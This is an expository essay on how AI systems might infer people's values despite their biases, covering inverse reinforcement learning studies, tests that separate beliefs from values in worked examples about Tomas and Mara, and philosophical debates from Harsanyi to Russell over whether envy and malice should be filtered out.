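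### Questions, news and a look inside

Since the theorem concerns only behaviour, knowing how a person reached a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one other possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

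If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question, because one version would calculate from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" means what its name suggests, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

The theorem also applies if we ask Mara what she wants. The model treats speaking as an action, so her complete policy already includes the answer she would give to any question. Her answers can still be very useful, because the assumption that people mostly mean what they say is often easier to defend than the assumption that their errors are random. But it isn't always safe to assume that people mean what they say. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 out of 7, though such ratings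 of past happiness were common. People who predicted how they would describe their happiness after a misfortune also gave higher figures than people who predicted how they would feel.

Interpreting how someone reacts to new information also requires an assumption. Suppose Mara's assistant shows her good evidence that the best-paid people on a team are no safer from layoffs than anyone else, and she switches to the job paying 80,000. She may have wanted security all along, as most people would conclude, or she may give in to whatever she heard last. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that those people like the product. The assistant could ask Mara again a month later, which would help if the choices people stick to are closer to what they want. That is another normative assumption, though Mara might accept it.

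## Programs that infer a person's values and biases together

A program can get past the impossibility theorem if its designer supplies assumptions about how people plan. Researchers have tried giving programs a list of possible biases, a set of tasks in which the person's goals are already known, or just the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

### A short list of possible biases

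Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that can explain an odd choice in three ways. The person may have a false belief, may have given in to temptation, or may have made a random error. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the person prefers the $110, because it is worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23. "Naive" people don't foresee this change in preference, while "sophisticated" people do and plan around it.

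The program analysed the routes that simulated people took to lunch through a small grid of streets. One person took the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passed a doughnut shop and the person went in there instead. Another took a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. For each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and error rate, the program calculated how likely a person with those traits was to take the observed route, and used that to calculate how probable the combination was. When someone ate doughnuts twice and took the long way to the café once, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

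Evans and colleagues checked the program against human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with the judges only shows that the program shares their assumptions, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human opinion.

The program can infer only the values and biases on its list. The list includes false beliefs but not betrayal aversion, so the program would probably attribute all of Tomas's refusals to a low opinion of strangers.

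### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody can list every human bias in advance, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn how a person plans. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged their chance of slipping, some were prone to temptation, and half also made random errors. The network had to infer the rewards from the movements. Its score was the share of the possible reward that an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

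To get around the theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans in the same way on similar grids, and then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the program was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they assumed that people plan nearly perfectly, so the program first learned to imitate an ideal planner and then adjusted to the person.

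| What the program did | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learned the planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from perfect planning, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Learned planning and rewards together from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The program that started from nothing inferred useless rewards, yet it predicted an ideal walker's moves on new grids more accurately (72.4 per cent) than the program that started from perfect planning (63.6 per cent). Someone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

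Learning the bias also meant losing some reward, because the network was only an approximate planner. For an ideal walker, a program with an exact model of planning earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias, and recommended a compromise between learning biases and assuming them.

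*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that gave people tasks with known rewards to estimate how noisy their choices are or what they believe about the consequences. An assistant could do the same with Tomas by watching him bet small sums on draws from an urn, where he presumably just wants the money. But what it learned would apply to how he judges strangers only if he thinks about people as he thinks about urns, and the trust experiments give some reason to doubt that.

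### What a mistake can reveal

With the right model of a bias, a program can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, because some biases make behaviour vary more with what the person wants. *Human irrationality* demonstrates this with simulated drivers who merge between two cars. The program must infer which of four reward functions a driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the program typically gives the true one a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than a guess. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if she values speed enough. A program that correctly models her short planning horizon typically gives the true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent.

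Some biased behaviour is also hard to explain as the pursuit of a value. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who crosses icy patches because she tends not to notice ice. They then fitted a standard program in which drivers see everything but may like driving on ice. Even when its settings for liking ice, impatience and error rate were chosen to fit her driving as closely as possible, the program reproduced it poorly, and its simulated driver sometimes never reached the destination. A program that allowed for inattention fitted much better. A mistake can therefore explain behaviour better than a value does when both explanations have to be simple, although a complicated enough reward function would fit any behaviour.

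The method has limits that matter for Tomas and Mara. Banerjee and colleagues specified what the drivers wanted and used their program to find only the biases. The program was also worse at detecting a tendency to overlook parked cars than a tendency to overlook traffic cones. The consequences of hitting a parked car were so bad that drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars anyway, so the tendency seldom showed.

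Recent work has moved from simulated people to real ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people who played a road-crossing game and 47 who played a driving game. Their program infers both the players' rewards, meaning what they want, and how far ahead they look at each moment. It predicted 64.7 per cent of moves in the crossing game and 71.8 per cent in the driving game, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard program. The inferred foresight also correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, so it probably captures something real. But the inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard program. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better model of how people plan, and an assistant using either program might serve much the same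 wants.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, programs that treated systematic biases as random error sometimes ended up further from the truth than their initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further off. A program that assumes she can see both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. Programs that assumed the right kind of bias often did much better, even when they were wrong about its strength.

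Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving in the same order. If a program is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about the odds the person uses to plan, it can't guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 from the person's actual one, a distance Skalse and Abate regard as very large. Tiny errors in the record of what the person did can be just as damaging. But a wrong value of β does no harm by this measure if the same β applies to all the person's choices.

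A small error about a person's beliefs can cause a large error about his values. Suppose Tomas thinks exactly half of strangers are honest. When he lends to a stranger, he feels a pleasure worth x if he is repaid and a pain worth x if he is cheated. These feelings cancel out on average, so he makes the same choices whether x is zero or 10 million. Now suppose a program infers that he thinks 51 per cent of strangers are honest. The program would then calculate that the feelings add an average of 0.02x to the value he places on each loan, which is 200,000 if x is 10 million.

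The simulations were more encouraging partly because they allowed few reward functions, at most 64 in the random test problems, whereas Skalse and Abate looked for a guarantee that covers every reward function. A designer can avoid the worst cases by ruling out extreme values. If x can't exceed 10,000, the same error is worth at most 200. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the limits have to include what the person truly wants.

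### People who are still learning

The programs described so far assume that the way people choose stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead studies what an observer can learn from someone who is still finding out what is good for them. It considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may choose badly at first, but their average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner keeps making random errors, but their estimate of what each option is worth approaches the truth.

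| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is best for the person | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How likely a Boltzmann-rational person with these wants would be to choose each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| How much each option is worth to the person | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee for no-regret learners comes from having the observer assume that whatever the person did last is best, so the observer does about as well as the person. The proof of the impossible entries uses someone who always chooses the same option. That person would behave the same way whether they found every other option worthless or exactly as good. Similarly, a long run of refusals doesn't show whether Tomas is horrified by lending or nearly indifferent to it.

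Neither guarantee covers Tomas well. If money is all he cares about, his refusals keep costing him money and he doesn't improve, so he isn't a no-regret learner, and an observer who copied his last choice would keep refusing too. The guarantee for Boltzmann learners is weak when the person chooses some option very rarely, and it applies only after they have tried every option, so it never applies if Tomas never lends.

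An accurate model of a person can also become wrong as the person learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows this mathematically for an algorithm's estimate of how a person weighs evidence. If Tomas's assistant teaches him how honest strangers are, it has to revise its model of him afterwards.

### Telling Tomas the odds

When a person's choices fit several explanations, observing them under different conditions may help show which is right. Rawat and Rust give a formula for how many facts about a person their behaviour leaves undetermined, even if they plan perfectly. With ten situations and two options in each, behaviour provides 10 numbers, but describing the person's discount rate, wants and beliefs takes 211. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that an observer can work out a person's wants, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where the same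 actions have sufficiently different consequences.

As an illustration, suppose Tomas plays the trust game with a safe $10, in which an honest stranger leaves him with $15 and a dishonest one with $8. His assistant considers two explanations of his refusals equally likely:

- **Pessimism:** he thinks 20 per cent of strangers are honest, and betrayal costs him nothing beyond the money.
- **Betrayal aversion:** he thinks 50 per cent are honest, and betrayal costs him a further $4.

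The threshold formula implies that a pessimistic Tomas would need at least 29 per cent of strangers to be honest and a betrayal-averse Tomas would need 55 per cent, so both refuse. If Tomas does the opposite of what he intends 10 per cent of the time, each refusal has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation, so a hundred refusals leave the odds between them even.

Now the assistant tells him credibly that half of these strangers are honest. A pessimistic Tomas should accept, because 50 per cent is above the 29 per cent he needs. A betrayal-averse Tomas has learned nothing and should refuse again. A refusal has a probability of 0.1 under pessimism and 0.9 under betrayal aversion, so one refusal moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of betrayal aversion. An acceptance would move them equally far the other way.

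The test can distinguish the two explanations only if the announced figure lies between the two thresholds. If the assistant truthfully told Tomas that 90 per cent of strangers in his town are honest, he would accept under either explanation, and the assistant would not learn which was right. It would have to find a group in which about half the strangers are honest, or change the sums at stake.

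### When he does not believe the announcement

A man who thinks four in five strangers are dishonest may well distrust anyone who tells him otherwise. If he doesn't believe the announcement, he is still choosing based on his old estimate, so his refusal is no better evidence of his values than his earlier refusals were. The assistant may then mistake his disbelief for a value.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a pessimistic Tomas would reject the announcement. His probability of refusing is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5, so a refusal raises the odds of betrayal aversion only to 1.8 to 1. Repeating the announcement hardly helps if a Tomas who rejects it once would reject it every time. After three refusals, an assistant that ignored disbelief would put the odds at 729 to 1. The correct odds are just under 2 to 1, and no number of further refusals could raise them above 2 to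 1.

The mistake could also persist, because an assistant that had concluded that Tomas simply minds betrayal would have no reason to show him more evidence about strangers. He would then keep turning down good loans. The people whose beliefs most need correcting may also be the most likely to reject the correction, so an assistant that used this test on many users would misread pessimists more often than anyone else.

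The announcement doesn't have to convince him completely, because a pessimistic Tomas would accept if it raised his estimate from 20 to just 29 per cent. The assistant could let him pick past borrowers from the records and contact them himself, or ask his sister to tell him what happened when she lent money. It could also ask Tomas how many of the next ten strangers he expects to be honest. If he still says two, the announcement hasn't changed his mind, and the assistant shouldn't draw conclusions from his refusal.

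Another approach is to offer Tomas a choice in which he can't lose money. He keeps $10 in cash whatever happens, and if he lets a stranger decide, the stranger either gives him a further $3 or keeps it. If Tomas cares only about money, he should accept, however few strangers he thinks are honest. If being betrayed feels as bad to him as losing $4, and he thinks half of strangers are honest, the offer is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4, or minus 50 cents, so he should refuse. With a 10 per cent error rate, a refusal again moves the odds to 9 to 1 that he dislikes betrayal itself, and this test doesn't require him to believe any statistic.

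This test can fail too. Losing a bonus may hurt less than losing money he already had, so a betrayal-averse Tomas might accept. A very suspicious man might refuse because free money from strangers looks like the start of a swindle. The assistant could check for such suspicion by offering the same $3 on a toss of Tomas's own coin. If he refused that as well, he would probably be suspicious of the offer itself or of the assistant.

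### A matching test for Mara

Mara's choice of the lower-paid job could also reflect either a value or a belief. Being ahead of her colleagues may itself be worth 15,000 a year to her, or she may expect rank to protect her from layoffs and value that protection at 15,000 a year. Either way, she takes the 70,000 job over the 80,000 one, however many times the assistant asks.

Suppose both employers now offer a contract that rules out layoffs for five years. If Mara wanted security, she should switch to the job paying 80,000, and if she wanted rank, she should stay in the one paying 70,000. With a 10 per cent error rate, staying moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of rank. Mara doesn't have to take her assistant's word for the guarantee, because she can read the contract and enforce it, though she might still doubt that the firm will last five years. Real employers won't rewrite contracts for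 a test, so the assistant would usually have to ask her to imagine the guarantee, and people don't always do what they say they would.

If she stays with the lower-paid job, the assistant can ask which she would choose if neither firm's employees could find out what their colleagues earn. Switching to the higher salary would suggest that she cares how she looks to her colleagues. To check for a bias in attention, the assistant could describe the offers twice, a week apart, with the colleagues' pay first one time and last the other. If her choice depends on the order, the 15,000 probably doesn't reflect a stable value.

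*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses programs that learn from people who judge a situation partly by what it is likely to lead to. In an example it constructs, even a slight confusion of means with ends leads a program to behave very badly by the person's own standards. If Mara wants rank only for security, a program that treats rank as her goal might find her a firm where she would earn more than everyone else because the owners have cut all the other salaries. Her job there might not be secure, since such a firm may be about to close.

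## Proposals to leave envy and malice out of the count, from Harsanyi to Russell

Suppose Mara's assistant runs its tests and finds that she simply enjoys it when her colleagues have less than she does. Economists and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether to ignore such wishes even when they are genuine, a proposal called preference laundering.

### Harsanyi's two exceptions

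The economist John Harsanyi believed that a person's own preferences are the only test of what is good for that person, and that moral decisions should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving everyone's preferences equal weight. In a 1977 essay he made two exceptions. The first was for mistakes, which he would correct through a form of preference purification. The second was for sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which may involve no mistake.

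Harsanyi, quoted in Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), argued that we count other people's preferences because we wish them well, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious man still belongs to the moral community, Harsanyi wrote, but "not with his whole personality," so his hostile preferences have no claim to be counted.

The second exception could matter when tormentors greatly outnumber their victims, even though victims usually lose more than their tormentors gain. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a large majority, so that adding up everyone's feelings could favour expelling the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare answered that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that at any intensity, there is some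 ratio of persecutors to victims at which the persecutors' satisfaction outweighs the victims' suffering. He also considers less extreme cases, in which racist or xenophobic preferences could tip a close decision about segregation or immigration.

Harsanyi's exceptions rely on a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, thinks this is unavoidable in any comparison of people's interests. He worries more about the first exception than the second, because officials could present their own preferences as what people "truly" want. By contrast, an assistant that ignored Mara's malice would at least be open about overriding something she wants.

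### Wishes about other people's shares

Harsanyi listed bad motives, while the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked at what a preference is about. Dworkin would count personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person will enjoy, but not external preferences, which concern what others will get. In his example, a white man applies to a state law school that excludes Black students. He may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one.

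He called counting external preferences a form of double counting. If officials add up what people want for themselves and then add what others want for them, each person's prospects depend partly on how well liked they are. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Hart that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove. He gives more weight to the argument that utilitarians count preferences because they believe everyone matters equally, and that a wish for some people to get less because of who they are contradicts that belief.

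Dworkin's rule removes kind wishes along with cruel ones. Bierbrauer's *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded* describes a case where removing both looks attractive. A planner divides a cake between Harry, who takes pleasure in whatever Draco eats, and Draco, who envies whatever Harry eats. If the planner counts both feelings, Harry gets less cake because he is generous and Draco gets more because he is envious.

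To see how much difference this makes, suppose the value of a slice rises with the logarithm of its size. Harry adds half the value of Draco's slice to the value of his own, and Draco subtracts half the value of Harry's. The planner then maximises

0.5 × ln(Harry's share) + 1.5 × ln(Draco's share)

and gives Harry a quarter of the cake. The result changes with the filter:

| What the planner counts | Harry | Draco |
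|---|---|---|
| Every preference | 25% | 75% |
| Everything except envy (Harsanyi in 1977) | 40% | 60% |
| Only what each wants to eat (Dworkin) | 50% | 50% |

If only envy is left out of the count, Harry is still worse off for being kind. Harsanyi later came to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

That view also has odd consequences. Dworkin would give no weight to an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. A planner who followed him would therefore have a reason to push the ascetic into consuming more. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two legal economists, point out that the planner would also have a reason to stop an opera singer from performing if she does it for the audience's pleasure and the fee alone wouldn't persuade her. To avoid this, Chang amends the rule to count what people want for their own lives, even if their reasons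 are moral or generous, and to leave out only their wishes about how others should live or fare.

It isn't obvious whether Mara's preference is personal or external. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good", and that a broad enough definition turns any external preference into a personal one. If rank is a good, then Mara wants something for herself, just as the law school applicant wants a place. If only things like pay and hours are goods, then her wish is about what her colleagues earn, and Dworkin would exclude it.

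### Goodin's case for laundering

Philosophers who worry about cruel preferences often turn to rights, which protect people however much others would enjoy harming them. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls this retreat from counting preferences premature. He thinks it seems necessary only because theorists treat a preference as just a ranking of outcomes. If they looked at what lies behind the ranking, they could often clean up a "dirty" preference before counting it.

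One of Goodin's justifications, which resembles Harsanyi's, is that the reasons for deciding by adding up everyone's preferences also limit which preferences can go into the sum. The other, as Bierbrauer explains it, is that people often don't want public judgements to reflect their own temptations and passing feelings. A prude with liberal views may admit that a neighbour's reading habits annoy him without wanting anyone to censor the neighbour's books. A planner who ignores that annoyance is doing what the prude wants.

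This second justification appeals to designers because it needs no moral judgement about the user. Mara's assistant could ask whether she wants it to consider her colleagues' pay when it looks for jobs. If she finds her own envy embarrassing, she may well say no, and the filter is then her choice. But the assistant should treat her answer with caution, because a taboo on envy could make people disown a wish they still act on, much as a taboo on vanity seems to have distorted the direct answers in Bottan and colleagues' survey.

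If Mara says yes, the second justification no longer applies. Bierbrauer makes the same point about a prude without liberal views, who would be happy for his disgust to count. Anyone who still wants to filter out such a preference has to justify overriding the person's considered wishes.

### When the filter makes everyone worse off

Kaplow and Shavell would count every preference, including the nasty ones. They expect a sadist's gain to be smaller than his victims' losses, and they suggest that policies that frustrate cruel tastes may weaken those tastes over time. They mainly argue that any principle for discounting people's preferences will sometimes recommend an outcome that everyone likes less. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it, so they conclude that no such principle should have any weight.

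The economist Amartya Sen had already described such a conflict. Two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One is a prude who would rather not read it, and the other would like to. If only these personal preferences count, the other man should get the book. But the prude would suffer more from the thought of the other man enjoying it than from reading it himself, and the other man would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more than the book. Both would therefore rather have the prude read it, so a planner who ignores their wishes about each other picks the outcome that both like less.

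Chang thinks a liberal can avoid the conflict. He starts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that people should be able to trade away their rights. If both men want to swap, nobody needs protecting from it. Chang generalises this into a rule that external preferences count when everyone prefers the same outcome, but not when interests conflict. He argues that principles of fairness exist to settle disputes, so they aren't needed when everyone agrees.

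Kaplow and Shavell find such a rule odd, because a tiny change in the facts could change the whole method of evaluation. If many people want a reform for spiteful reasons and it leaves one man a penny better off, everyone gains, so the spite counts. If the reform costs him a penny instead, the spite no longer counts. Chang accepts this result because in the second case the man has to make a sacrifice, however small, to satisfy other people's wishes about him, and he can ask why he should.

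Chang's rule would permit some deals based on positional concern that a strict filter would miss. Suppose Mara would pay up to 5,000 a year for a title senior to her colleague Dan's, and Dan, who doesn't care about titles, would accept the junior one for 3,000. If she pays him 4,000, each is 1,000 better off by their own standards. An assistant that gave no weight to rank would see only that Mara was losing 4,000. Under Chang's rule, it could recommend the deal as long as nobody else minded. In a real office somebody probably would, and one envious colleague is enough to end the unanimity, because Chang counts every preference when he tests for it. Mara and Dan could still make their deal, but the rule would no longer give the assistant a reason to propose it.

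Even a strict filter doesn't have to imply that Mara is wrong about what is good for her. Chang quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that leaving out antisocial preferences means only that they "have no claim on us". An assistant could likewise decline to look for badly paid colleagues on Mara's behalf without telling her that she wouldn't enjoy having them.

### Russell's formula

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) applies Harsanyi's theory to value learning. He recommends putting a cautious "thumb on the scales" against what he calls negative altruism, the pleasure a person takes in others being worse off. Unlike a greedy person, who takes Bob's food in order to eat it, a negatively altruistic person is happier when Bob loses it even if nobody gets it.

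Few people are sadists, but Russell thinks envy and pride are common and work much like sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was fairly happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

The formula in Russell's notes covers two people. Let A be Alice's own well-being and B be Bob's. Alice cares about Bob to the degree C. Envy, E, and pride, P, both apply to the difference between them:

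Alice's utility = A + C × B − E × (B − A) + P × (A − B)

Collecting the terms gives

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × A + (C − E − P) × B

If envy and pride together exceed care, the number in front of B is negative, and Alice is happier when Bob does worse. Take C = 0.1, E = 0.2 and P = 0.1, and an act that costs Alice 1 and Bob 10. Her utility changes by

1.3 × (−1) + (−0.2) × (−10) = 0.7

so she wants to do it. With E and P set to zero, the change is

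1 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2

and an assistant that used this version would refuse to help.

In his slides for the talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell says flatly that machines should "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. In his book, he more cautiously raises the possibility of giving pride and envy "little or no weight" and then lists difficulties.

Giving envy and malice little weight is very different from giving them none. Suppose a crowd of people with Alice's original coefficients watches Bob lose 10 while losing nothing themselves, and Bob compares himself with nobody. Each onlooker gains 2, so six of them outweigh his loss. If a machine halves E and P, each onlooker gains 0.5, and it takes 21 to outweigh his loss. If the machine sets E and P to zero, each onlooker loses 1, so no crowd can outweigh it. Chang makes the same point about persecution, arguing that a discount only changes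 the ratio at which the persecutors win.

For a machine that serves everyone equally, however, the filter may change nothing. Suppose Bob has the same coefficients as Alice and the machine adds their utilities. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.3 from Alice and −0.2 from Bob, or 1.1 in total. Without envy and pride, the weights are 1 and 0.1, which also total 1.1. In this formula, one person's desire to be ahead cancels the other's. The filter matters when some people are more envious than others, or when a machine works mainly for one person. Russell expects household robots to work mainly for their owners, because a robot without some loyalty to its owner would leave to help people in greater need, and nobody would buy one.

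The filter conflicts slightly with the rest of Russell's theory. He argues that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be, and he said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in alignment plans to install a single universal set of values. Ignoring envy is a much smaller imposition than installing such a set, but it is still a value judgement that a machine would not learn by watching envious people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list antisocial preferences among the challenges for any attempt to align AI with what people prefer.

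### What else goes out with envy

Russell himself raises the difficulty that care and envy can offset each other, so that neither shows in a person's choices. Imagine one Alice who cares only about herself, so that C, E and P are all zero. A second Alice has C = 0.3, E = 0.2 and P = 0.1, so E and P together cancel C. Neither Alice would give up any of her own well-being to help or hurt Bob, so no choice between her well-being and his would tell them apart. Once E and P are removed, the first Alice still gives Bob's well-being no weight, but the second gives it a weight of 0.3. A machine acting for the second would give up 1 unit of her well-being to bring Bob 4, which she has never chosen to do. If the machine mistook the first Alice for the second, it would give up her well-being for Bob even though she doesn't care about him.

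Pride may also do some good. Russell suggests that it could be essential to self-esteem, and he lists an Olympic medal among his examples of positional goods. Suppose a runner can enter a slow race and probably win, or enter a faster one, run a slightly better time and finish fifth. An assistant that gave her pride no weight would not count the likely win in favor of the slow race. Yet few people would call her wish to win antisocial, even though it requires others to lose.

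Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility theorem with Mindermann, has asked how wanting higher status differs from wanting others to have lower status. In the formula the two are equivalent, because Alice's pride rises by the same amount whether she gains 1 or Bob loses 1. Real people may treat them quite differently. Mara's assistant could ask whether she would like a raise of 5,000, and whether she would like each of her colleagues to take a pay cut of 5,000. If she wants the raise but is horrified by the cut, she isn't malicious, even though either would put her further ahead.

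That suggests a narrower filter, which would count the satisfaction Mara gets from rising but not from other people falling. It would work for running times and skills, which everyone can improve at once, but not for a single promotion, because whatever raises Mara's chances lowers somebody else's.

The most serious problem is that a complaint of injustice can look exactly like envy. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of fairness in which, for two people,

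U = own money − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

The α term has the same form as Russell's envy. The β term is the opposite of pride, because these people also dislike being ahead, though no more than they dislike being behind.

The model helps explain what people do in the ultimatum game. Bob proposes a division of $10, and Alice either accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. If her α is 1 and he offers her $2, the offer is worth 2 − 6, or −4, to her, so she refuses, as she would any offer below about $3.33. Refusing costs her $2 and Bob $8, and a machine using Russell's formula could explain her choice by setting E to 1. Once it had set E to zero, it would accept $2 on her behalf, or even one cent, so anyone who knew this would offer her one cent.

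The same thing could happen at work. Suppose a woman can earn 60,000 at a firm that pays men the same for her job, or 61,000 at a firm that pays them 75,000. She prefers the first. A filter that deleted her dislike of earning less than others would send her to the second, and would attribute her willingness to give up 1,000 to envy.

Russell allows that some people want to avoid severe inequality and that machines could take this into account. But a machine would first have to distinguish that wish from envy. It could check whether someone who objects to being underpaid also dislikes being overpaid, as many of Shigeoka and Yamada's respondents seemed to, or whether they object when a stranger is underpaid. Either test could mistake a justified complaint for envy, because people who have been cheated often complain only about their own case.

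Choices in laboratory games need the same kind of interpretation. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes money-burning games, in which people accept a cost to make others worse off, from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. In both cases one person pays to reduce another's money, but the two-person formula leaves out what the other person did first, which is where the cases differ. Anger also complicates interpretation, as in Russell's example of a frustrated parent who slaps a ten-year-old and regrets it at once. A machine should usually attribute the slap to a lack of self-control, and correct for that before looking for malice to filter out.

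Russell also considers using machines or schools to make people less envious and more caring. He finds the idea tempting but advises extreme caution. If a woman stopped minding that she earned less than the men around her, she would be easier to satisfy, but her employer could also underpay her more easily.

### What the filters do to distrust

Most distrust is about what might happen to the person who feels it, so it should pass all of these filters. The filters give different results when the distrust is about what might happen to somebody else.

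| Tomas refuses to lend because | Harsanyi in 1977 | Dworkin | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He might lose his money | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| He would hate to be betrayed | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| He would rather help his own people | Counts | Left out | Counts |
| He wants the stranger's people to do badly | Left out | Left out | Left out |

In practice, even the first two kinds could fall foul of a filter if the learner mislabelled them. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust experiment, a betrayed player ended up with $8 and the partner with $22, a difference of $14. If players minded that difference to the degree E, and had no pride or care, the lowest chance of honesty they would accept is

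p = (2 + 14E)/(7 + 14E)

When a random draw decided the outcome, the average threshold was 0.32, which implies an E of only about 0.025, so envy explains very little of the players' caution. When a person decided, the average was 0.54. A learner with no term for betrayal would have to attribute this greater caution to envy as well, with an E of about 0.28. If it then set E to zero, it would calculate that a 29 per cent chance of honesty was enough, and would trust strangers with its user's money at odds the user had rejected. Removing envy is safe for distrustful people only if the learner can already identify their other reasons for refusing.

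Hostility can also look like caution. Suppose Tomas says he won't lend to the stranger because the stranger's people cheat. He may sincerely believe this, in which case the assistant should check the figures with him. Or he may dislike them, and a filter for malice would miss it because he presents it as a low estimate of their honesty. The assistant could test for this by offering him the chance to make loans that a bank he trusts has fully guaranteed. If he agrees to lend to other borrowers on those terms but not to this group, he probably isn't worried about losing his money.

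A filter might also make the opposite mistake and discard a choice as envy when it comes from a zero-sum belief. Someone who thinks in zero-sum terms may oppose another group's success because she expects to lose by it. Suppose Alice believes that she will gain 2 for every 10 Bob loses. She will accept an act that takes 1 from her and 10 from Bob, even if she bears him no ill will. She needs evidence about whether she would really get the 2.

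The third row of the table depends on whose money is being used. Under Chang's version of the rule, Tomas may use his savings to help people he feels close to, for the same reason that the ascetic may live simply. If he ran the town's loan fund, the same sympathy would be favouritism, which Chang would keep out of public decisions. An AI system that learned from Tomas's private lending and then managed the fund would show the same favouritism unless somebody had told it to treat private and public lending differently.

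American law already filters out some hostile preferences. Chang cites a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child for marrying a man of another race. The Court recognised that racial prejudice existed but refused to let the law give effect to it.

Resentment is the most doubtful item on Harsanyi's list. The Black patient who avoids drug trials because of Tuskegee is being cautious about her own treatment, which every filter allows, but she may also want the institutions responsible to suffer for what they did. Russell treats revenge as a common form of malice that helps keep people in line, and thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Armstrong's suggestion is more generous to victims, because it would drop wishes for other people's suffering but keep wishes for punishment that deters and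 for retribution on behalf of someone who was wronged. With either approach, an assistant could help the patient demand an independent review of the trial or compensation for the families of the men in the Tuskegee study. The two approaches would differ over a survivor of the study who wanted the doctors punished even though it would deter nobody.

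## Taxing spending on status: what changes when envy is ignored

Filtering Mara's envy would affect her and perhaps a few colleagues, but a government's decision about whether to count envy affects tax rates for millions of people. Economists have calculated how much the rates depend on that decision.

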